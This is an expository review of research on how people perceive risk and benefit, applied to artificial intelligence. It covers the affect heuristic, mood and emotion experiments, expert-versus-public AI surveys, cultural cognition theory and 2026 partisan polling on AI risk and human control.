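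When researchers compare average ratings across hazards, the size of the relation between perceived risk and benefit depends on which hazards they include. In the 1978 study, average risk and benefit ratings had little systematic relation, and the averages that Fox-Glassman and Weber published give a correlation close to zero. Their list includes surgery, police work and fire fighting, which people rate as both dangerous and valuable. Researchers learn more by taking one hazard at a time and asking whether the people who think it riskier also think it less useful.

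Careful thought could also explain Alhakami and Slovic's finding. People might work out a technology's overall balance of good and bad, then give that balance as their answer to both questions. Finucane and colleagues designed two experiments to test whether feeling was responsible.

### Time pressure and one-sided information

In the first experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to answer each question within 5.2 seconds, while the others had no time limit. Time pressure should strengthen the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit if it came from a quick feeling, and weaken it if it came from careful thought.

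Time pressure strengthened the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit. For each item, Finucane and colleagues calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across the students in each group. The average was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, and the correlation was more negative under pressure for 19 of the 23 items. The largest difference was for alcoholic drinks, with a correlation of −0.71 under pressure and 0.07 without it. Hurried answers usually contain more random error, which pushes correlations towards zero, so these figures probably understate the change.

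The experiment was small, with 28 students in one group and 26 in the other. For most single items, including nuclear power, the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance. The time pressure was also mild. The relaxed students took about 127 seconds to rate the risks of all 23 items, or 5.5 seconds per item, while the hurried students took 4.4. One extra second was probably not enough for people to replace a feeling with an analysis.

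The second experiment is better evidence. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Each student was randomly assigned one of four types of text, which said that the risks were high, the risks were low, the benefits were high or the benefits were low. The low-risk text on nuclear power mentioned federal inspectors and the industry's safety record but no benefits. Students who read it lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61, and they also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02.

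In ten of the 12 combinations of text and technology, the rating that the text did not address moved in the direction the affect heuristic predicts. The heuristic shows up in averages, but many individual judgements don't follow it. Among individual students, the texts changed the intended rating only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

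Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They used the same technologies and texts and registered their plans in advance. These were the average changes in the rating that each text did not mention:

| What the text said | Prediction | Average change on a 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
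| Risk is high | Judged benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Judged benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Judged risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Judged risk rises | −0.14 |

The first three predictions held. The fourth failed, as it had for two of the three technologies in 2000. People who learned that a technology was not very useful did not conclude that it was more dangerous. Perhaps the information was too dull to change how they felt about the technology. Efendic and colleagues also suggest that people may know that useless things are seldom very risky.

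Some of these changes might come simply from rating the same thing twice, so we can compare people who read opposite texts. Relative to where they started, those who read about high benefits ended up 0.48 points lower on risk than those who read about low benefits. Those who read about high risks ended up 1.75 points lower on benefit than those who read about low risks. Both effects are real, but information about risk changed people's view of benefits much more than information about benefits changed their view of risk. If AI is similar, a frightening news story may reduce its perceived benefits more than an advertisement reduces its perceived risks.

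### How good news about benefits can lower judged risk

Suppose a patient is thinking about an AI system that reads breast scans. On a scale from −5 to 5, her liking for it is 0, and she puts its risk at 6 out of 10. Suppose also that each extra point of liking lowers the risk she perceives by half a point:

judged risk = 6 − 0.5 × liking

She then reads that the system cuts the wait for results from two weeks to an hour. The article gives no rates for missed tumours or false alarms. Her liking rises to 1.2, and her judged risk falls to 6 − 0.6 = 5.4. The starting values are invented, but the fall is about the size that Efendic and colleagues found for texts about high benefits. A patient who judged the risk separately from her liking for the system would be just as pleased about the shorter wait but would still rate the risk at 6.

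Conversely, if the patient reads that the system has wrongly alarmed many women, she may decide that it is slow or a waste of money, even though the article mentioned neither speed nor cost.

It is uncertain whether liking links the two judgements, because neither the original experiment nor the replication showed that the texts changed people's ratings by changing their feelings. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", in which case the two questions already overlap. The experiments show that information about either risk or benefit changes people's judgement of the other, and the affect heuristic is a plausible explanation.

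### Does a bad mood make everything seem riskier?

The patient's feelings in this example are about the scanner itself, so they are integral. In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky studied feelings that come from elsewhere. Students read what looked like newspaper reports, some of which described a death by leukaemia, fire or murder, and then judged how common various causes of death were.

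Students who had read about a death gave higher estimates. The increase was about as large for unrelated causes as for causes similar to the one in the story, though Johnson and Tversky had expected it to be greatest for similar ones. A sad story in which nobody died also raised the estimates, and a happy story lowered them. The students seemed to respond more to how the story made them feel than to what they learned from it. If the same is true of judgements about AI risk, reading about a plane crash before taking a survey could raise someone's p(doom).

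In *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being* (1983), Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore offered the explanation that people treat their current mood as information about whatever they are judging, unless they notice where the mood came from. In their best-known study, an interviewer telephoned students on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Students reported being less satisfied on rainy days. But when the interviewer first asked casually about the weather, the difference largely disappeared, apparently because students on rainy days then attributed their low mood to the weather instead of their lives.

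Later studies have cast doubt on this result. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared weather records with the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans in *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (2013) and found no reliable effect of the day's weather. Stevie Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine experiments on mood and life satisfaction, most with far more people than the original, and found effects that were small at best. These results make it unlikely that a rainy morning has much influence on people's views of AI, but they don't refute Johnson and Tversky's finding about risk, because both teams studied life satisfaction.

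Research on how mood interacts with the affect heuristic is also inconsistent. Daniel Västfjäll and colleagues (2014) found that bad moods strengthened the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. Efendic and colleagues asked American participants how pleasant they felt and found a stronger inverse relation among those who felt better. That effect was small, and few participants felt bad, so it may not replicate.

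Incidental mood would also have to last to explain lasting differences in how people see AI. A person who reads a sad story today may read a happy one tomorrow, so these influences should mostly cancel out across many people and days. They matter more when an event puts a whole country in the same mood during polling, as happened in the United States in 2001.

### Fear and anger

Johnson and Tversky treated feelings as simply good or bad. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner showed in *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001) that this is too coarse. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but frightened people feel unsure what will happen and unable to control it, while angry people usually feel sure who is to blame and able to do something about it. Lerner and Keltner argued that this sense of certainty and control, or the lack of it, carries over to other judgements. They found that fearful people made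 pessimistic estimates of risk, while angry people made optimistic ones, much as happy people did.

About two months after the attacks of September 11, Lerner, Roxana Gonzalez, Deborah Small and Fischhoff tested this in an experiment with 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, chosen to represent the country. They randomly assigned people to tasks that brought out different emotions about the attacks. For example, some wrote about what made them afraid and others about what made them angry. Both groups then estimated the chance of various harms over the next year.

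People in the fear group gave higher estimates and planned more precautions than people in the anger group. The same pattern appeared among people who were already fearful or angry before the experiment. Women gave higher estimates than men, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap. Fearful and angry people also held different views about what the government should do.

The answers were far too high in every group. On average, people put their own chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year at about 20%, which would have meant more than 50 million injured Americans. Anger lowered people's estimates and so made them more accurate, but only by accident, because their anger was not evidence of how likely another attack was. A calm view of AI can likewise be correct without being based on evidence about the risk. People also thought the average American was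 more than twice as likely to be hurt as they were, which resembles the gap between social and personal risk that Eom and colleagues found for AI.

Later research supports the effect of fear more clearly than the effect of anger. Shaina Wake, Jolie Wormwood and Ajay Satpute (2020) combined 68 samples totalling 9,544 people and found an average correlation of 0.22 between fear or anxiety and a more cautious response to risk, meaning higher estimates of danger or less willingness to gamble. The results varied widely, and many of the studies measured people's existing anxiety without changing it. Rebecca Ferrer and colleagues (2017) found that anger made men more willing to take risks but had no such effect on women.

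Researchers have studied positive emotions less. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases is probably more hopeful than cheerful. In *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments*, Lu, Efendić and Feldman designed a replication of the 2001 study that added hope.

A survey that asks only whether people feel negative about AI will mix fear and anger together. A parent who is afraid of where AI is going and an illustrator who is furious with the company that copied her drawings might both tick "negative". Lerner and Keltner's theory suggests that the parent would give a higher p(doom). But the illustrator's anger is about AI itself, and it might lead her to expect the worst from everything AI companies make. The 2001 theory was mainly about emotions carried over from unrelated situations, so it doesn't settle which effect would be stronger.

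### Liking and risk in 71 AI scenarios

Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany studied how people weigh the risks and benefits of AI. The journal *AI & Society* published their 2024 paper, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, as *Charting the AI perception gap* in 2026. Each participant rated 15 statements, chosen at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI will improve our health" and "AI will destroy humanity". They rated how likely each outcome was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall.

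The public sample consisted of 1,100 Germans, selected to resemble the population in age, gender, region and social background. To recruit experts, the researchers wrote to about 450 AI researchers, asked them to pass the invitation on, and received 119 usable responses. The term "expert" applies loosely to some of these respondents, since 51 rated their own expertise as "well-informed" and 11 as "basic knowledge".

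The researchers converted every scale to run from −100 to 100. These were the averages:

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen within ten years | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Personal risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The experts expected more of the scenarios to happen and were less worried about them. Even so, their overall rating was slightly negative.

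In both groups, people who saw more risk saw less benefit. The correlation was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts, so perceived risk accounted for about 41% of the variance in perceived benefit for the public and 9% for the experts.

The researchers then used regression, which estimates how much each rating contributes to a person's overall verdict when the other stays the same. For the public, the best-fitting formula was:

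value = −3.6 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

For the experts it was:

value = −10.1 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

A rise of 10 points in perceived risk therefore lowered the overall verdict by 3.6 points among the public and by 2 among the experts. Benefits counted for about twice as much as risks among the public and three times as much among the experts.

PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* reports this as two groups using different internal formulas. The formulas do differ, and the public's gives more weight to risk, but this explains almost none of the gap in overall value. Putting the public's average ratings of risk and benefit into the experts' formula gives about −20, practically the same as the public's own −19.7. The public values AI less because it sees more risk and less benefit.

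Risk and benefit together explain 82% of the variance in the public's overall verdicts, but 55% in the experts'. For many members of the public, all three questions seem to measure roughly how much they like AI. The experts seem to distinguish more between them. This may be because they know more about particular uses of AI, but they also differ from the public in age, gender and occupation, and people who chose a career in AI probably liked it to begin with.

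### Why a negative correlation does not prove bias

PsyPost also writes that both groups "exhibited what psychologists call the affect heuristic". The heuristic predicts a negative correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, but so do several other explanations, some of which involve no bias.

The statements themselves produce some of the correlation between higher risk ratings and lower benefit ratings. Anyone who reads "AI will destroy humanity" should rate it as very risky and not at all useful. Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 statements, so some drew more of the grim ones than others. Those people would report higher risk and lower benefit on average, even if everyone felt the same about AI.

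A single sensible belief can also affect both answers. Someone who thinks AI systems make many mistakes should expect an AI doctor to be more dangerous and less useful, because mistakes cause both problems. If that belief comes from experience, the correlation reflects what the person knows.

The argument that risk and benefit should go together in the real world doesn't help much here either, because it depends on societies having already got rid of things that are both dangerous and useless. Cars and antibiotics have been around long enough to go through that selection. Most of the 71 statements describe things AI has not done yet, so nobody has had a chance to ban the bad ones, and there is no particular reason to expect the risky ones to be useful.

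To find a bias, researchers have to show that irrelevant information changes a judgement, as Finucane and Efendic's teams did for nuclear power. Researchers could test this for AI by telling a random half of a sample that an AI system is fast, then asking everyone how often it makes dangerous errors. Part of any effect might still be reasonable, because people may assume that a hospital would not use a fast system unless somebody had checked that it was safe. To allow for this, researchers could tell everyone the system's error rate. If people who had read about its speed still thought dangerous errors less likely than the others did, that would be strong evidence of bias.

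Brauner's team also mapped each topic by perceived risk and benefit in a companion paper about the public alone, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The aim is to show which uses of AI people agree about and which are likely to cause conflict. Such maps are useful whether or not the affect heuristic explains them, because a government that wants to introduce an AI system needs to know how people see it.

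### Making a distant risk feel close

Some people may think an AI catastrophe is possible but feel nothing about it because it seems remote from their own lives. Psychologists call this remoteness psychological distance. An event can seem remote because it is far off in time or place, because it seems unlikely, or because it would affect people one doesn't know.

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested whether language models could reduce it. Their system asks a person about their circumstances, then writes the opening of a story in which a policy problem affects their own life. The person continues the story for about six minutes, and the system suggests the next few words whenever they pause. The researchers ran two experiments, neither about AI risk. In the first, with 1,007 Americans, the treatment group wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist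 because of cuts to science funding. In the second, with 894 participants, the treatment group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. In each experiment, one comparison group read a story by a human expert on the same general topic, and a second used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

The personal stories made both problems feel closer, by almost the same amount each time. The effect on what people wanted the government to do was far less consistent:

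| Effect in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect on attitudes in the second experiment because satellite security divides people less. But they had also increased the number of attitude questions from two to seven, after answers to the first two barely changed. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the topic and how much from the better questions.

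Such stories might make people take AI risk more seriously, and they worked even on people with a low opinion of AI. But in the first experiment, the problem came to feel much closer without people changing their minds about what to do. A vivid story also contains no evidence about how likely the event is. If it raised someone's p(doom), it would do so through imagination, and an equally vivid story in which AI cured that person's illness might lower it again.

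The effects were larger among people who knew little about the topic. In the science experiment, those who already knew something about research funding hardly changed their attitudes. The Harvard talk also had the largest effect on newcomers. People who have already thought about a risk may have formed a feeling about it that six minutes of writing, or an hour of listening, can't easily change.

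## Worldview and politics, from the 1982 cultural theory to party splits over AI

Research on dread left differences between individuals largely unexplained. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky suggested that people focus on dangers that support their view of a good society. An argument about reactor safety would then be partly an argument about who should have power. American polls from 2026 show a political gap over AI that was absent in 2023, so the theory may now apply to AI.

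### Four ways of life

Douglas and Wildavsky's cultural theory describes ways of life on two dimensions. "Group" is how much people depend on one another. People compete and fend for themselves where group is weak, but do many things together and value solidarity where it is strong. "Grid" is how much rank and role limit what a person may do. In a high-grid society, sex, age, family and office largely decide who gets which job, while in a low-grid society anyone can take any role.

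The two dimensions give four ways of life, and the theory links each to particular fears:

- Individualists (weak group, low grid) want people to be free to trade and compete. They tend to dismiss environmental and technological dangers, because accepting them would justify restrictions on business.
- Hierarchists (strong group, high grid) want an orderly society in which people respect authority. They also play down technological dangers, since a claim that industry is unsafe suggests that the people in charge are incompetent. Crime and disobedience worry them more.
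- Egalitarians (strong group, low grid) see commerce and industry as sources of inequality, and readily believe that they do harm.
- Fatalists (weak group, high grid) feel that other people run their lives, and see little point in trying to reduce risks.

The Yale law professor Dan Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, separates two claims in the theory. The first is that beliefs about danger help sustain a way of life by giving its members a reason to blame and restrain anyone who breaks its rules. The second is that individuals tend to adopt beliefs that support their own way of life. Someone who resents big business will believe that a factory's fumes cause cancer more readily than the factory's owner will. Neither claim implies that the fumes do or don't cause cancer.

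### What each way of life should fear about AI

Douglas and Wildavsky wrote mainly about pollution and nuclear power. To extend their theory to AI, we can ask how each way of life would gain or lose if people came to believe in a particular danger:

| Way of life | Reason to play down AI risk | Reason to take it seriously |
|---|---|---|
| Individualist | Safety rules would restrict inventors and companies | Governments or a few large firms could use AI to watch and control people |
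| Hierarchist | Warnings question the competence of the officials and executives who back AI | AI could weaken the authority of experts, employers, parents and the law |
| Egalitarian | Talk of extinction may look like the industry boasting about its own power | A few rich companies own the technology and could take most of the gains |
| Fatalist | Worrying achieves nothing | Bad things happen to people without power |

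Cultural theory's prediction is clearest for egalitarians, who should worry most about lost jobs and powerful companies. But they also have a reason to distrust warnings about extinction, since many come from people who work in AI. Hierarchists should be the most conflicted. They value obedience to authority, so an AI system that escapes human control ought to alarm them, but warnings about one also imply that respected institutions are reckless.

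Because cultural theory can give each worldview reasons to worry about AI and reasons not to, it could fit almost any poll result about "AI risk" after the fact. Researchers could test it more fairly by asking about specific dangers and fixing their predictions beforehand. For example, the theory would predict that individualists worry more about government surveillance than about unregulated companies, and that egalitarians do the opposite.

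Fatalists would be easy to misread in a survey because they can worry about AI without wanting any policy. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. That sounds like fatalism, but it is also a fair description of how little influence one truck driver has over AI.

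### Cultural cognition

Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, made the first attempts to measure these worldviews in surveys, using a separate scale for each. Later researchers found that answers to the items within a scale often did not correlate, and that the same person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism. The theory makes no clear prediction for such a person. Claire Marris, Ian Langford and Timothy O'Riordan (1998) surveyed 129 residents of Norwich, England, and could clearly assign only 32% to one of the four types.

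Kahan and his collaborators replaced Dake's scales with two. One runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism, and respondents are asked, for instance, whether the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights. The other runs from individualism to communitarianism, and respondents are asked whether the government interferes too much in everyday life. The two scores give each person one position on a map. In American samples, answers to the items within each scale are consistent, with a reliability (Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1) above 0.70.

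This scheme has no fatalists. Kahan says he never understood why a weak group and a high grid should make people fatalistic, and he puts "hierarchical individualists" in that corner instead. His example is a cowboy who resents outside interference but expects everyone on his ranch to know their place. He isn't worried about climate change, but he does worry that people who break social norms will bring disorder.

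Kahan calls his approach cultural cognition, his term for people's tendency to form beliefs about danger that fit their group's values. Douglas and Wildavsky had argued that people hold such beliefs because the beliefs support their way of life, but that doesn't explain how any individual comes to hold them. Kahan proposes several psychological mechanisms to explain this, and two matter most here.

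The first is identity-protective cognition. A rancher who says that cattle are warming the planet may lose the respect of friends and customers, while his opinion won't affect the climate. He therefore has a strong, probably unconscious, motive to believe what his neighbours believe. The second is biased assimilation, in which people accept evidence that supports their existing views and find fault with evidence that doesn't. Two groups can therefore disagree more after reading the same balanced article.

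Kahan's main survey evidence concerns the "white male effect", the tendency of white men in the United States to rate many risks lower than women and minorities. In a national sample of 1,800 people, he and his colleagues found that very low ratings from white men with hierarchical values accounted for the whole difference in environmental risk perception. He argues that these men have the most status to lose if people come to see industry as dangerous.

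### How much do worldviews explain?

Critics have several objections to this research, including that worldviews explain little. In Norwich, the correlations between worldviews and perceived risks were very low, and ratings of dread and similar qualities explained far more. That comparison is a little unfair, because the link between dread and perceived risk is partly circular. The pattern of fears in Norwich still matched the theory.

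Another objection is that the scales are too close to the risk perceptions they are meant to explain. One of Kahan's individualism items is the statement that government regulations are almost always a waste of time and money. People who agree with it will probably also reject claims of danger that lead to regulation, and calling this an effect of worldview adds little. Sander van der Linden (2016) argued in *A Conceptual Critique of the Cultural Cognition Thesis* that the approach is partly circular and measures political ideology more than culture. Kahan replies that in his studies worldviews predicted risk perceptions better than ideology did. The items are also very American, as Mary Douglas herself told Kahan, and he expects a direct translation to work badly in Sweden or Brazil.

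It is also hard to show that worldviews cause anything, because nobody can assign them at random. The anthropologist Steve Rayner argued that worldviews belong to institutions, and that people take on different ones as they move between the office, the university and home. Kahan thinks this is wrong, but that researchers could test it by moving people between such settings at random and seeing whether their views of risk changed. He knew of nobody who had tried.

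### The nanotechnology experiment

Researchers can, however, randomly assign information and see whether people with different worldviews react to it differently. Kahan, Braman and colleagues did this in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), with a technology most people had never thought about. *Nature Nanotechnology* published the final version as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

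Nanotechnology is engineering on the scale of atoms and molecules. In December 2006, over 80% of survey respondents said they had heard little or nothing about it. Among people who knew something about it, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. Many researchers concluded that people would come to like nanotechnology as they learned more about it, but Kahan and colleagues expected information to divide them.

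They surveyed about 1,850 Americans online. Everyone read a short, neutral definition of nanotechnology, and about 350 of them also read two paragraphs in random order. One listed possible benefits, such as stronger materials, faster computers, new medical treatments and cheaper energy. The other listed possible dangers, including invisible spying devices and harm to people who breathe in the particles. Everyone then chose one of four answers, from "risks greatly outweigh benefits" (scored here as 1) to "benefits greatly outweigh risks" (4).

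Earlier pollsters had questioned the same people before and after giving them information, a design with the same weakness as the Harvard study. These were the average scores:

| Worldview | No information | Balanced information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
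| Egalitarian communitarian | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

Information did not change the overall average, but it widened the gap between the cultural groups. Egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable to nanotechnology than hierarchical individualists without information, and clearly less favourable with it. Liberals and conservatives also changed places, with liberals falling from 2.78 to 2.62 and conservatives rising from 2.66 to 2.71.

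Kahan and colleagues also explained why people who already knew about nanotechnology liked it. Individualists were more likely to have heard of it, and they tend to see less risk in most technologies. People who knew about nanotechnology were also less worried about guns, nuclear power, mad cow disease and the internet, and learning about nanotechnology is very unlikely to have reduced their worry about mad cow disease.

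The effects were small. After reading the text, the two most opposed groups differed by 0.24 points on a scale with a range of three points. Kahan's later summary makes the division look much larger, with 86% of hierarchical individualists and 23% of egalitarian communitarians thinking the benefits outweighed the risks. Those percentages are predictions from a statistical model that holds other characteristics constant. They probably describe people with strong values, whereas the groups in the table include everyone on one side of the average.

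The statistical evidence is also modest. At most about 90 people of each type can have read the text, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a difference in the expected direction to count as significant. Hierarchy also mattered less than the theory suggests, since hierarchical and egalitarian communitarians shifted towards seeing risk by the same amount.

Other research suggests that such polarisation is uncommon. In three experiments on contested topics such as gun control, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) found that people on both sides usually moved in the direction of the evidence they read, even when it went against their views. Nanotechnology never became a major political issue in the United States. The nanotechnology experiment is therefore better evidence that a new technology can divide people by worldview than that it will.

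### Conservatives and AI in 2021

*Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021), an early paper on politics and AI, reported a gap in the opposite direction. In its five studies, conservatives were less comfortable with AI than liberals, or trusted it less.

Kahan expects people who favour hierarchy and free markets to play down technological risks. Castelo and Ward instead expected conservatives to see more risk in AI, because earlier research had described them as more sensitive to threat and uncertainty. Some of that research has not held up well. For example, earlier studies found that conservatives' skin reacts more strongly to unpleasant images, but Bert Bakker and colleagues (2020) found no such difference in larger samples.

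In Castelo and Ward's first study, 400 Americans recruited online read about AI's achievements and about two worries, that it would take jobs and that it might develop its own goals and hurt humans. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how risky AI was and how comfortable they would be relying on it. More socially conservative people were less comfortable with AI for medical diagnosis (a standardised effect of −0.13), for driverless cars (−0.19) and in general (−0.15). They also saw more risk in the two specific uses. The link between conservatism and the perceived risk of AI in general was so weak (0.08) that it could easily have been chance.

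Castelo and Ward used a mediation analysis to argue that perceived risk explains conservatives' discomfort with AI. For medical diagnosis, conservatism lowered comfort by 0.12 in total. It raised perceived risk by 0.13, and each unit of perceived risk lowered comfort by 0.67, so the path through risk accounts for about 0.13 × 0.67 = 0.09 of the 0.12. This calculation assumes that perceived risk causes discomfort. People might just as well call an AI doctor risky because they dislike the idea, as the affect heuristic predicts.

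In the second study, the political difference appeared for tasks with serious consequences but not for trivial ones, which fits the idea that risk is involved. But conservatism alone explained only 1% to 4% of the variance in comfort in the first study, and gender mattered more consistently, with women about 10 points less comfortable than men. Castelo and Ward studied particular uses of AI and explicitly excluded systems with human-like abilities in all areas.

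### Has AI followed the path of nanotechnology?

Polls from September 2026 show the American left more worried about AI than the right, which was not so in 2023:

| Question | Liberals or Democrats | Conservatives or Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2023 (YouGov) | 42% | 45% |
| The same question, 2026 (YouGov) | 61% | 44% |
| AI's risks are very serious, 2026 (YouGov) | 53% | 29% |
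| AI is developing too quickly, 2026 (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% |

The first two rows compare liberals with conservatives, and the others compare Democrats with Republicans. The third comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where independents fall in between, at 45%. The fourth comes from the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults that Labow describes.

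The gap seems to have changed direction since 2021, but the evidence for a full reversal is weaker than it looks. Castelo and Ward asked about comfort with AI doctors and driverless cars, and someone could be uncomfortable with both without expecting AI to end humanity. On the one question YouGov asked in both years, the gap grew from almost nothing.

This resembles the nanotechnology experiment, in which liberals became less favourable than conservatives after reading about the subject. It also fits the prediction that egalitarians will distrust a technology that a few rich companies own. But biased assimilation should have made conservatives less worried as they learned more, and their concern hardly changed. Biased assimilation also doesn't explain the timing, because AI was already in the news constantly by 2023 and the two sides still agreed.

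Party politics may explain the timing better. Fortune reports that President Trump opposes slowing AI down because of competition with China. Most Americans (67%) disapprove of his handling of AI. Many people take their view of an unfamiliar policy from politicians they like or dislike. Liberals may have become more suspicious of AI partly because a president they oppose supports it, while conservatives heard more warnings about AI and more reassurance from their own side, with little overall effect. If this is right, the gap could shrink or reverse under a Democratic president who promoted AI. Worldviews change slowly, so cultural cognition would predict a more stable gap.

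Polls alone can't separate these explanations. An experiment could show people the same AI policy and tell a random half that Trump supports it and the rest that a leading Democrat does. Researchers could test for an effect of worldview by repeating the nanotechnology experiment with balanced text about a still-unfamiliar AI risk.

Matthew O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,524 American adults about six uses of AI. Two cultural values, individualism and egalitarianism, helped to predict whether people wanted AI used and how they wanted it governed. So did general risk aversion and scepticism about technology. These correlations date from before ChatGPT, so they don't explain why the political gap opened later.

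### Four groups of Americans

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, interpret more recent data as support for cultural theory. They used latent class analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers, to analyze 5,255 Americans' responses to nine questions about AI. They found four groups: "Concerned Pragmatists" (42.8% of the public), "Extreme Alarm" (29.1%), "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5%) and "AI Ambivalent" (10.6%).

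People who were more concerned about AI also thought that speeding, drunk driving and similar problems in their community were more serious. Rafe and colleagues argue that a worldview shapes both sets of answers.

This looks to me more like a problem for cultural theory than support for it.

Cultural theory doesn't predict this pattern very well. People in each way of life are supposed to fear some dangers and dismiss others, like the cowboy who ignores climate change but worries about disorder. People who worry about both AI and drunk driving may be more prone to worry by temperament. Some people also tend to pick the strongest answer on any survey question, which alone would make the two sets of answers correlate.

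### Why both parties want human control

Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious, but eight in ten adults, including similar shares of both parties, want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, Labow reports.

Part of the explanation is that people must be quite worried to answer "very serious", but need only a little worry to want human control. For a rough estimate, suppose that worry follows a bell curve with the same spread in each party. If 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans are worried enough to answer "very serious", the average Democrat is about 0.63 standard deviations more worried than the average Republican. If about 80% of people pass a lower threshold, that would include roughly 88% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans, so the gap would shrink from 24 points to 17.

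People must therefore have reasons to want human control that don't depend on how worried they are, and cultural theory suggests some possible ones. A hierarchist may want machines to obey the proper authorities, an individualist may want to run their own life, and an egalitarian may want to restrain AI companies. All three can support "human control" because the phrase doesn't specify which humans would have it.

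Respondents to the AP-NORC question could also call everything important, so agreement might weaken if human control required a tradeoff. A September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll suggests that some agreement would remain. When asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, 86% said yes and 9% said no. Even if Republicans made up 30% of the sample and every opponent were a Republican, only 30% of Republicans would be opposed.

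The parties differ more on what else AI policy should achieve. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats put more on limiting environmental harm. A law that kept AI under human control but seemed to help China could divide them. Neither party has a clear advantage so far. 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% say neither can do a good job.

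### Left and right in seven countries

Outside the United States, left-right position may matter less. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Neither ideology nor trust in government predicted how strongly people agreed that AI needs regulation. People agreed more strongly if they saw AI as a high risk or knew more about it.

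This analysis included ideology and perceived risk together. If being on the left makes people see more risk, and seeing more risk makes them want regulation, adjusting for perceived risk hides the effect of ideology. Combining seven countries could also hide differences between them, since "left" means something different in China than in Brazil.

A second part of the study avoids the first problem. Lundgren and Tallberg showed people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and war. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. People on the left and right had similar preferences on all three features.

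These results are compatible with the American polls. The survey measured what rules people want, which American parties also mostly agree on. It took place nine months before the polls that show the party gap, and only about a seventh of the sample was American.

### Differences between countries

The preference for safety over innovation was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it was small enough to be due to chance, although China was among the countries that most supported regulation in general.

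For *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Mengchen Dong and colleagues (2024) asked 500 people in each country about AI systems working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. People rated which human qualities each job needs, such as warmth or fairness, and how far AI could have them. The more AI seemed to fall short of what a job needs, the more people feared it in that job. People in one country might therefore fear AI judges more than people in another because they expect more warmth from a judge, or because they are more doubtful that a machine could be fair.

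Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and lowest in Türkiye, Japan and China. The model fits these differences, but the evidence for it is correlational. A person who already dislikes the idea of an AI judge may say that AI lacks fairness, warmth and everything else a judge needs.

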